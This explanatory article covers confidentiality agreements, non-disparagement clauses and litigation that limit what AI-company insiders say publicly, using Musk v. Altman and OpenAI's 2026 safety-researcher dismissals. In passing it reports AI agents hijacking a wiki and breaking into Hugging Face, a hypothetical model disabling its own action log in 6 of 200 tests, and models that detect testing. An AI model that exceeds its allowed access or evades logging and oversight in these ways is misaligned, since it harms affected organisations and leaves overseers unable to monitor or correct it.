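# What insiders can and cannot say publicly about AI companies: confidentiality, litigation and inconsistent statements

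## Who the insiders are and what kinds of limits they face

An insider is a current or former employee, executive or board member of a company that builds large AI models. The best known of these companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its rivals Anthropic, Google and xAI. Contractors, investors and outside evaluators see some of the same material, but from outside the company and usually under their own agreements. Insiders often decline to discuss their companies in public, usually by saying "I can't comment." They say this under several quite different constraints, not all of them legal.

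### What insiders know

Some of what insiders know concerns incidents. OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, hijacked a German wiki site. Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the company reportedly knew about it for months and disclosed nothing until independent researchers made it public. During those months, outsiders who asked whether the agents had taken over a website could not have checked the answer. At about the start of October 2026, OpenAI announced, at a time and in words it chose itself, that it had alerted more than 100 organisations to "misaligned agent activity".

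Safety test results are even harder to check, because the company that runs a test usually also decides whether to publish the results. Outside evaluators help a little. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI gave two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, six days of access. Critics thought METR got too little time and access.

Some insiders also know about quarrels among colleagues and how executives treat the board that supervises them. When OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, they said publicly that they had lost confidence in him but gave little detail. Sworn accounts came years later, through a lawsuit. At the 2026 trial, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, board members testified that Altman had not been truthful with them. Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" and denied any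 intent to deceive.

Insiders also disagree about what their company is like. Jeremy Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, told the same jury that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety. Hearing from one insider doesn't tell an outsider which view the people who stay quiet hold.

These limits matter more because no one else routinely publishes the facts. Nolan's article slightly overstates the control AI labs have when it presents them as the only ones deciding, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. Governments can also demand documents. California's attorney general issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI that same week, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. But such investigations tend to start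 after something has gone wrong, and what investigators collect does not automatically become public. Most of the time, the public depends on what the company chooses to publish and on what insiders are able and willing to add.

### Four meanings of "I can't comment"

Suppose Ruth tests models for safety at an AI company. She knows that in 6 of 200 test runs, a model the company is about to sell switched off the log that recorded its actions. The public doesn't know about this test, which the company left out of its published safety report.

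If Ruth emails that unpublished test result to a reporter, she almost certainly breaches her confidentiality agreement (NDA), a contract not to disclose specified non-public information. The company can sue her and ask a judge to order her to stop. A court's protective order, which limits who may see or use material from a lawsuit, can also forbid speech. So can a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company even with true or already public statements. In these situations "I can't" is literally true, although much depends on who is listening. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, on OpenAI's October 2026 dismissal of three researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. As Bullock reads existing law, it protects Californian whistleblowers from dismissal if they go to the government, law enforcement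 or someone inside the company, but not if they go to the press or a private group. On that reading, Ruth might safely send the state's attorney general the figure she may not send the reporter, provided the law covers the subject.

Now suppose Ruth reveals nothing confidential. She writes on her own social media account that AI companies ought to publish every safety test they run. If she never signed a non-disparagement clause, she has broken no contract and the company would have no case against her. In many circumstances her manager could still dismiss her for the post, because employment in nearly every US state is "at will", which means that an employer may end it for any reason that no statute or contract rules out. Speech is lawful if nobody can win a case against the speaker for it, and protected if the employer breaks the law by punishing her for it. Much of what an employee might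 want to say about safety is lawful but unprotected.

Lawsuits create a different risk. Ruth leaves the company and tells an interviewer, "Management buried that test." Two years later, investors sue the company and call her as a witness. Under oath she is more careful, saying that the report left the test out but that she doesn't know who decided that or why. Both statements may be honest, though the first was less exact. The company's lawyer will read the interview aloud and ask which version the jury should believe. Lawyers call this kind of attack on a witness's credibility impeachment. Jurors may then stop believing even the part Ruth is sure of, the 6 runs in 200. She faces this risk even though no one has sued or threatened her.

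Lawyers can also use an insider's private words. In the lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a business, Elon Musk's lawyers showed the jury the private journal of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, including a passage on how he might gain as much as $1 billion. Excerpts had come out earlier in the case. Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* reports that authors and newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright in New York then demanded the journal too, and that OpenAI objected to a "severe invasion of privacy". An insider's financial stake can be used in a similar way. When Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified for the company, Musk's lawyer had him tell the jury that his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $50 million.

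Even if the company released Ruth from every promise, assured her in writing that it wouldn't retaliate, and no lawsuit were in sight, she might still say nothing, because the colleagues who wrote the safety report are her friends, or because she hopes to work at one of the few other companies that do this kind of testing. Achiam's testimony gives some idea of how unpleasant open disagreement at work can be. At a company-wide meeting in February 2018, he told Musk, who was leaving OpenAI, that racing to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) looked unsafe. Musk called him a jackass. His colleagues later gave him a golden trophy of a jackass, so in that instance dissent also earned him some standing, which an employee whose colleagues side with the boss wouldn't get.

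A single act can run into several of these limits at once. Ruth's email to the reporter would breach her NDA, probably end her job, upset her friends and leave a written statement that a lawyer could later quote. These limits need different remedies. A legislature can void a contract clause or make retaliation illegal, and a witness may become less cautious once the litigation is over, but no statute can make Ruth's old team stay friends with her. A listener who hears only "I can't comment" can't tell which limit she means.

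### *Musk v. Altman* and the course of a lawsuit

Many OpenAI insiders have spoken under oath in *Musk v. Altman*. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it some $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. He dropped his fraud claims just before trial, Fortune (2026) reported, which left two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint: breach of charitable trust (misusing assets given for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else). He also accused Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, of aiding the breach of trust. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was trying to help his own company, xAI. The trial opened in federal court in Oakland, California,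 in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May the nine advisory jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had missed the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) noted, and she dismissed the claims. The jury never decided whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity. Within a day Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced on social media, The Decoder (2026) reported, that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but there has been no firm news of an appeal since.

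Any US civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out the alleged facts and the legal claims. These allegations are still untested. Plaintiffs can also start again. Musk first sued in a San Francisco state court, then withdrew before a hearing, changed lawyers and refiled in federal court with Microsoft as an added defendant, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Judge's ruling gives Musk green light to press forward*. He also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that keeps things as they are while a case runs, to block an early version of OpenAI's restructuring. The court refused, according to a later filing by OpenAI (2026). A defendant can ask the judge to dismiss the complaint by arguing that the law would offer no remedy even if every alleged fact were true. If that fails, the defendant files an answer that responds to the allegations, and may countersue. OpenAI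 (2025) did both in a single document, filed on 9 April 2025.

In the next stage, discovery, each side obtains evidence from the other and from third parties. This can take a year or more, mostly out of public view. Lawyers demand emails, messages and planning papers. They can also send a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, to people who are not parties to the case, including former employees with no stake in the dispute. When the two sides disagree over what is fair to ask for, a judge decides. In *Musk v. Altman*, according to Law360's record, a magistrate judge (who handles such preliminary disputes) ordered OpenAI in September 2025 to produce key planning documents about its restructuring. Weeks earlier, a magistrate judge had blocked OpenAI's request for more material on Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company.

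Discovery also includes depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial, usually in a conference room with no judge present, while a court reporter makes a transcript. Lawyers use depositions to learn what a witness knows and to commit the witness to one account, since they can produce the transcript if the story changes at trial. Sometimes jurors watch a recording instead of hearing the witness in person, as the Oakland jurors did with Musk's former chief of staff, Sam Teller.

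Once the evidence is gathered, either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on the ground that the parties have no real dispute about the facts that matter. OpenAI and Microsoft asked for it, arguing that Musk had sued too late. According to the Daily Journal, Gonzalez Rogers refused because Musk offered a different timeline that put his claims inside the three-year window for breach of charitable trust. Her refusal meant only that a jury had to settle the dates. But in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, Musk's lawyer presented it as confirmation of "substantial evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had lied, a kind of reading that insiders named in such rulings have reason to dislike. The jury later settled the dates against Musk.

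At trial, the side that called a witness asks questions first, and the other side then cross-examines. Gonzalez Rogers split this trial into a liability phase and a remedies phase, the second to be held only if Musk won, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. She also told the jurors that lawyers' questions and statements are not facts, an instruction that is also useful to anyone following a trial through the news. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Altman whether he knew that Tasha McCauley, a former director, had accused him of creating a "toxic culture of lying". Altman said he was not aware of it "in those words". The phrase is Molo's account of what McCauley said, and only her own testimony could show whether it was accurate.

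The losing side can appeal, but appeal judges look for legal errors in the trial record. They hear no new witnesses and seldom disturb a finding of fact that has decent evidence behind it. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge in Musk's case suggested he might struggle on appeal because the date his time to sue ran out was a factual question, and she saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer.

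The verdict in the Oakland case did not resolve Musk's antitrust claims, which accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of unlawfully restricting competition. Within hours of the verdict, both sides turned to a possible second phase on those claims (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*). By 10 July Musk had won an order that could get them considered, although the judge was sceptical of them (Swift and Wilts, 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*). A separate lawsuit in Texas accuses OpenAI and Apple of conspiring to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled in September 2026 on undisclosed terms (凤凰网, 2026, *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋*), and a jury in Fort Worth will hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027. Insiders who know anything relevant to either case remain possible witnesses, even if they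 have already testified.

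## Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

Almost everyone who works at a large AI company has signed a confidentiality agreement. This agreement is usually the first reason an employee turns down a reporter's question. Trade secret law and company policy also impose duties, which partly overlap with those in the agreement.

### Where the duty comes from

Employees normally sign an NDA when they join. A typical one defines confidential information as more or less anything non-public about the company's research, products, finances, staff and customers, whether or not it is valuable or marked confidential. Such a definition covers both Ruth's test result, in which a model switched off its own log in 6 of 200 runs, and the date of an office move.

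Trade secret law applies even to people who haven't signed a confidentiality agreement. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 sets two main conditions for information to count as a trade secret. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily work it out. Most US states, including California, have similar laws, as do the UK and EU countries.

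A training method that makes a model cheaper to run would easily meet both conditions. Ruth's figure is a harder case. Failed research can count as a trade secret, because a rival who learns that a method doesn't work saves the cost of trying it. But a rival would learn very little from a bare count of failures. The company would mainly be keeping the figure from its customers, and a judge might doubt that this is the kind of value Congress meant, though her NDA covers the figure even if it isn't a trade secret.

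Company policies are more detailed than confidentiality agreements. They typically specify which apps employees may use for work, who may open which files, and who must approve conversations with outsiders. An employee can break these rules without disclosing anything, for example by opening a document she had no reason to read. The company could dismiss her for that, but it would seldom have much basis for a lawsuit.

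Most of these policies stop mattering to an employee once she leaves, but her NDA still applies. Many NDAs have no end date, so they last until the information becomes public other than through her own breach. A trade secret lasts as long as it stays secret and valuable, which in AI may not be long. If an employee made no written promise, her duty of confidentiality under English law narrows when she leaves. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), the Court of Appeal held that a former employee must keep trade secrets and comparably sensitive information confidential but may use the rest of what she remembers.

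### What the duty leaves out

An NDA restricts the disclosure of information, so it doesn't prohibit opinions that reveal none. A non-disparagement clause can prohibit such opinions, which is why companies sometimes ask for both. Former employees may also keep using their general expertise. Ruth has learned how to design a test that catches a model tampering with its records, and she may use that skill for a new employer, but she may not bring her old employer's test questions. California courts strongly protect this freedom because state law voids most contracts that keep people from working in their field. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), an appeals court refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they would have permanently kept a trading firm's former employee out of the securities business.

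The duty also does not cover information that is already widely known, and a secret sometimes becomes widely known during a lawsuit over it. *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* concerned a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The California Supreme Court decided in 2003 that a judge could forbid people to post a trade secret online without violating their freedom of speech. But the next year an appeals court lifted the order against posting the program, because so many people had already posted it that it was probably no longer a secret.

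### What a company can do about a breach

The company's quickest remedy is to dismiss the employee. It doesn't need a judge's approval, and in most of the US it doesn't have to prove that the employee broke a rule. It can also ask a court for an injunction ordering the employee not to disclose the information, but this is mostly useful before the information is out. Afterwards the company can claim damages, but for a breach of contract it has to show how much money the breach cost it. If Ruth's figure appeared in a newspaper and a customer cancelled a $2 million order, the company would have to show that the customer cancelled because of the article. In discovery it would also have to give Ruth's lawyers documents about the test, which it may badly want to avoid.

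Trade secret claims can be far more expensive. A federal court may award the company's losses plus any further gain the other side made, and may add up to twice that sum if the disclosure was wilful and malicious. A $2 million loss could become a $6 million judgment, before legal fees. Stealing trade secrets is also a federal crime that carries up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors must prove that the thief intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically. That fits an engineer who sells a design to a rival much better than one who sends a safety finding to a journalist without payment. Still, even a weak claim is frightening to someone who has to pay her own lawyer.

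### Jacob Coxon's general warning

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on X that the people developing AI sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade is out. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the post had more than 115 million views within days. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months. By his account, employees there have to stay six months before their stock vests, or becomes theirs to keep, so he left with none.

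Giving up his Anthropic shares made him more believable. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", although he still owned equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before. Giving up the shares did not release him from any promise he had made to Anthropic to keep its information confidential.

Very little of what he said comes close to falling under that duty. His main worry was a prediction that companies under pressure to race will have to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing their models. He also said that models know when someone is testing them, and called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He knew this from the inside, but it was no secret, because researchers outside the big companies had noticed the same behaviour much earlier. They included Mikita Balesni, then at the research group Apollo Research, whom OpenAI later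 hired and dismissed. Perhaps the most revealing remark was that Anthropic's concerns about its competitors sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China". A broadly worded NDA might in principle cover remarks about the mood in the office, but it is hard to imagine a company suing over them.

A senior colleague publicly agreed with Coxon, as Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). So at least two people at Anthropic felt able to voice a very alarming view under their own names. Neither the view nor the resignation is evidence of a hidden incident. The headline on the Axios interview called Coxon a whistleblower, which usually means someone who reports particular wrongdoing, and he reported none. His NDA may have kept him from giving specifics, but he also said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast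 its competitors, which he had no need to say if he was only holding back details.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Balesni around 1 October 2026. Their jobs involved both handling secrets and dealing with outsiders. Korbak and Balesni worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, as Forlini reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). Korbak and Balesni also studied whether people can follow a model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another program can check that text for signs of trouble, provided it reflects what the model is doing. Wang helped lead the work on safety cases, which are documents that argue from evidence that a system is safe enough to use.

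The investigation of the three researchers reportedly began with a suspected leak to the press. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published an article about OpenAI's new Astra model, whose design was said to improve performance while making the model's reasoning less visible to humans. Later that month OpenAI's security team called the researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) attributes this account to the Wall Street Journal. The team found chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, whose messages were set to disappear.

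OpenAI has never published details of the alleged misconduct. A spokesperson said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), and the company referred to a pattern of misconduct. *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026) reports that the company also said its safety teams see internal material that requires deep trust. On 9 October, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

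That second statement was a reply to a four-page letter, which the researchers had published the day before and addressed to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied that they were the source for The Information's article. They said they had acted within "the working norms of the time", and warned that if normal conduct could become grounds for sudden dismissal within a month, everyone at OpenAI would be "left guessing where the line is". Forlini reported that they also feared the company would use their case to justify giving METR and other auditors less access.

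Each of them described being told something different:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, aloud and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said that the reason she got was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department hadn't done so. By her account, which Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, retold, she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes.
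- Balesni said that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He had been working on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning readable, and the letter describes him as taking care to remove sensitive details from material before he shared it.

The case is commonly described as OpenAI dismissing three people for leaking. If Wang is right about the reason, that description is wrong about her, because opening an email isn't disclosing it. Opening it could still break a policy, and OpenAI's first statement mentioned rules on "accessing" information as well as handling it.

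The accounts of Korbak and OpenAI may both be true. Someone's job can include talking to METR even if a particular message, or the app used to send it, breaks the rules. OpenAI refers to established procedures, while the researchers refer to working norms. In many workplaces the written procedures are stricter than everyday practice, and people object only when something goes wrong. To settle the matter, an outsider would need the messages, the written policy and some idea of how managers usually applied it, none of which is public.

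It is also unclear what the information was. Nolan cited a Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, whereas Free Press Journal described the suspicion as one about internal model designs. The difference matters because the layout of a company's servers is useful to an attacker but rarely tells the public much about safety, while a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to read is both a valuable secret and a safety problem.

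OpenAI did not at first name an outside organisation, but the press later identified the recipient as Greenblatt. His employer at the time, Redwood Research, was one of the two groups that OpenAI had let in after the Hugging Face break-in, so the company had approved some contact with Redwood. It is unclear from public accounts whether the Signal chats had anything to do with that work. The disappearing messages don't prove much, because people use the setting for ordinary privacy as well as to hide things, and once the messages are gone neither side can easily show what was in them.

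Constantin reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) that, at the end of October, the researchers maintained they had never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with Korbak's role, since METR could hardly have investigated the break-in without seeing confidential material. The researchers presumably mean that they never shared any without permission, so the dispute is again about what OpenAI permitted.

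On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent Altman 11 sets of questions, with a deadline of 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", though the law probably doesn't protect disclosure to an outside safety group.

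OpenAI and an employee had disagreed before about whether a document shared with outsiders was sensitive. In April 2024, as Riley recalled, the company dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document on safety with three outside researchers.

### From an opinion to an infrastructure detail

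Suppose Ruth still works at her company, has signed an ordinary NDA but no non-disparagement clause, and is talking to a reporter. Here are some things she might say, roughly from safest to riskiest.

1. "I think this product is unsafe." If the product is on sale, she has given an opinion about something the public can already see, and she has disclosed nothing. Her manager might still dismiss her for it. If the product is unannounced, the word "this" gives away that it exists.

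2. "Companies that are racing each other will skip tests." Coxon said much the same. It's a prediction that anyone with experience of the industry could make. It would sound different if the reporter had just asked about her own company's launch last week.

3. "Our new model's reasoning is harder to monitor than the old one's." This depends on the date. OpenAI has acknowledged as much about Astra in its own published paper on the model, as Koch pointed out, so an OpenAI employee who repeats it today adds nothing. Before the company published the paper, the same words would have breached an ordinary NDA.

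4. "That article about our model got it right." The article is public, but until now it was a rumour, and Ruth has turned it into a fact. Most NDAs leave out information that is already public. Whether that exception covers an insider's confirmation of a leak is open to argument, and a cautious employee won't confirm even what everyone believes.

5. "We have a bad test result that we haven't published." Ruth gives no figure and no details. She has still revealed that the result exists, which her NDA almost certainly covers. A rival could do nothing with the sentence, so a trade secret claim would be weak, and the company would struggle to put a price on the harm. It would probably just dismiss her.

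6. "The model switched off its log in 6 of 200 runs." This is a plain breach of the NDA, and the company could at least try to argue that the figure is a trade secret. It is also the first sentence on the list that gives the public something specific enough to check, or to ask the company about.

7. "It got in through an account that all our logging servers share." Here Ruth has the weakest excuse. The company probably has a good trade secret claim, and an intruder could use the detail tomorrow. Readers who already know about the 6 runs learn little more about whether the product is safe.

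Leaving out the shared account would make Ruth's disclosure much less harmful, but it would still be unauthorised. An employee who removes the sensitive details from a document is deciding for himself which details are sensitive, and his employer may not accept his judgment. This may be part of what went wrong for Balesni, if his account is accurate.

What Ruth can say also depends on who is listening. If her manager has asked her to brief an outside evaluator who has signed his own NDA, she can give him the figure and probably the shared account too, because that is part of her job. If she then continues the conversation on her personal phone, or tells him about a second test that the manager didn't mention, she may exceed her permission without noticing. Safety staff who work with outsiders every week run this risk far more often than colleagues who don't.

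### Why companies want secrecy, and what it can hide

There are good reasons for much of this secrecy. Details of servers and accounts help intruders, some of whom may be employees. A few weeks before the October dismissals, police arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met, Free Press Journal reported. A company that spends heavily on finding a better training method will also want to stop a rival from getting it by hiring one of its employees. Safety staff investigating misuse may read users' conversations with a model, which those users never agreed to have shared.

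Secrecy can serve safety. If Astra's design makes a model more capable and less readable, leaking the details would help other companies build unreadable models too, so people who worry about such models have particular reason to want the design kept secret. A company that fears leaks may also show its most worrying results to fewer employees, which would leave its own safety team knowing less. This is the most charitable reading of OpenAI's remarks about trust.

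These reasons justify protecting particular kinds of information, but not an agreement that covers everything non-public. A company can use such an agreement to withhold a bad test result as easily as a server password. In a 2024 open letter, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Koch and his co-authors, some of whom help AI whistleblowers, likewise complained that each company that polices itself "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". Their best example is the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed only after Hugging Face had announced it.

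Internal safety results are confidential until the company chooses to release them. According to Casar's letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this from the New York Times, which presumably got it from an insider who wasn't supposed to talk. They complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar. Yet Constantin reported that, on the day of the new letter, OpenAI announced that its new monitoring system had raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the break-in.

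The October dismissals are weaker evidence of concealment than Koch suggests. Nobody has shown that the information concerned misconduct, and Nolan noted that it might have had nothing to do with the break-ins. But the dismissals show how such a dispute favors the company. OpenAI could publicly accuse the researchers of a pattern of misconduct without giving details. The researchers can deny it, but they can't safely publish any surviving messages to prove that they contained nothing sensitive, because OpenAI might call that a new breach.

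Korbak and colleagues asked for "well-defined internal procedures" for working with outside experts, not for a right to publish what they knew. OpenAI could provide such procedures without revealing any secrets. They would have helped Korbak, since the company wanted him to talk to METR. They would do much less for Ruth, because the managers who left her figure out of the safety report would also decide who was allowed to hear it.

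## Promises not to criticise the company

Suppose Ruth resigns and never mentions the test. On a podcast, she says only that she wouldn't let her own children use the product. Her NDA doesn't cover the remark, but if she also signed a non-disparagement clause, she has probably broken it.

### What the clause covers

Some non-disparagement clauses cover only malicious or untrue remarks. Broader ones cover anything that could hurt the reputation of the company, its products or its managers, even if it is true.

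A broad non-disparagement clause covers much more than the law of defamation, which applies to everyone without any contract. Ruth defames her company if she tells other people something false that damages its reputation. In the United States, the company can't win a defamation case over a true statement, or over a pure opinion that nobody could prove false. English law is harder on speakers, because Ruth would have to prove that what she said was true, but she wins if she can. Truth gives her no such defence against a broad non-disparagement clause, because the company would be suing her for breaking a promise not to criticise it, and true criticism breaks that promise too.

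| What Ruth says | Ordinary NDA | Broad non-disparagement clause | Defamation (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model switched off its log in 6 of 200 runs." (true, unpublished) | Breach | Breach | No |
| "A regulator fined the company last year." (true, widely reported) | No | Breach | No |
| "I wouldn't let my children use it." (opinion) | No | Breach | No |
| "They never test anything." (false) | No | Breach | Possibly |
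| "The model they'll announce in June is superb." (unannounced) | Breach | No | No |

Companies usually buy this promise when someone leaves. Fortune (2023) explained during that winter's layoffs that departing employees usually have to sign a non-disparagement clause and a promise not to sue to get severance pay. Twitter was then offering up to three months' pay and Salesforce up to five. Most American employers don't owe severance, so the employee is offered money she had no right to, and she can turn it down. The clause may also be mutual, so that the company promises not to disparage her either, which may matter a good deal to someone who has just lost an argument with her boss and needs a new job.

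### The OpenAI exit agreement

OpenAI's exit agreement was a worse deal for departing employees, because the company offered most of them nothing they hadn't already earned. Kelsey Piper, then a journalist at Vox, revealed the agreement in May 2024. In the passage Willison quotes on his blog, she wrote that it barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

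OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, share-like claims on its future profits, which vested over several years. Under the company's paperwork, leavers had to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days to keep units that had already vested. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue over things that happened in the job, but OpenAI's also contained the lifelong promise not to criticise the company and the ban on mentioning that promise.

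In two cases that Vox examined, departing employees had seven days to accept the offer, and OpenAI resisted when people asked for more time to find a lawyer. The company could also apply pressure by restricting sales of units. OpenAI's units don't trade on a stock exchange, so staff could sell them only when the company arranged a sale to investors. One former employee who refused to sign and hired a lawyer then heard that OpenAI might let him keep his units but stop him from selling them.

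The agreement's ban on acknowledging that it existed was perhaps its most effective part. A reporter who heard "I can't comment" from a former employee couldn't find out that a contract was the reason. People about to join OpenAI couldn't learn from former employees what they would have to sign when they left. Departing employees who might have refused together mostly had to decide alone, within a week.

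Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and didn't sign. He told the New York Times that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million and that he was prepared to lose all of it. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, he put it at about 85% or more of his family's net worth. He also wrote there that he still wasn't completely free to speak, because of what he had signed when he joined. By not signing when he left, he kept the right to say the things in the second and third rows of the table, but not the one in the first.

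Altman replied on X the day after Piper's first article, writing that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said that the provision should never have been in any document and that he was embarrassed because he "did not know this was happening". He added that the company had been fixing the paperwork for about a month.

A few days later Vox published documents that made this harder to believe. Altman's signature, dated 10 April 2023, was on the founding papers of the holding company that managed staff equity, and several passages gave OpenAI sweeping powers to take back units or block their sale. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the head of human resources, had signed termination paperwork in which the threat was explicit. Kwon said his team had caught the problem about a month earlier, and that it was his fault it had gone on so long.

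Altman's signature doesn't prove that he knew, because chief executives sign long legal documents that their lawyers have summarised for them, sometimes badly. But it does show that he approved the document that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. Nobody has publicly produced a counterexample to his claim that OpenAI never took anyone's equity. The claim is less reassuring than it sounds, though, because OpenAI had no need to carry out the threat against people who signed.

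Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left about a year earlier, was one of them. He wrote on X that he had signed only to avoid losing his vested equity, and that the agreement offered him nothing else in return. He had left on very good terms, so he assumed that OpenAI asked the same of almost everyone.

### The exception for mutual clauses

Within a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo could keep his. It also said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from the old ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

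That exception probably left out few people, but they may have been the ones with the most to tell. The clause in a standard form is one-sided, and a departing employee usually needs bargaining power to get a promise in return, such as a senior post, a good lawyer or a grievance the company would rather keep out of court. An executive who left after a quarrel with Altman is much more likely to have one than an engineer who left for a better salary. OpenAI hasn't published the number or the names.

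The exception for mutual clauses was defensible, because under such a clause the company has made a promise too, and the former employee may want to hold it to that. If OpenAI gave up only its own rights, it would still be barred from criticising someone who was now free to criticise it. It could have written to each of these people and offered to cancel both promises, but nobody has said publicly that it did.

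After the reversal, several former employees announced that OpenAI had released them. On LessWrong, two writers listed people who had left OpenAI's safety and policy teams and invited them to say whether they were free to criticise the company. Such a statement is useful evidence that the standard clause no longer bound the speaker on that date. It doesn't show that the speaker may discuss unpublished test results, because the release left the NDA in place. It also doesn't rule out a later agreement, such as one settling a dispute.

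Silence is much harder to interpret. Suppose ten people left the same team, seven say that OpenAI has released them, and three say nothing. One of the three may have a mutual clause that she isn't allowed to mention. Another may have ignored the question because he has a new job and doesn't want to discuss the old one. The third may never have seen the question. An outsider who concludes that OpenAI has forbidden all three to speak is probably wrong about at least one of them.

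### Anthropic's earlier clauses

Anthropic had also used such clauses, though on a smaller scale. At the end of June 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that the company had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the same page a few days later that the company had never tied the clauses to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had decided that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the clauses since 1 June.

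That starting date is about two weeks after Piper's article on OpenAI, so the publicity may well have prompted the change. McCandlish also told people who had already signed that they were free to say so, and that Anthropic wouldn't enforce the clause against anyone who raised safety concerns. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher, replied that his had been clear and had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence or terms, though Anthropic had by then released him.

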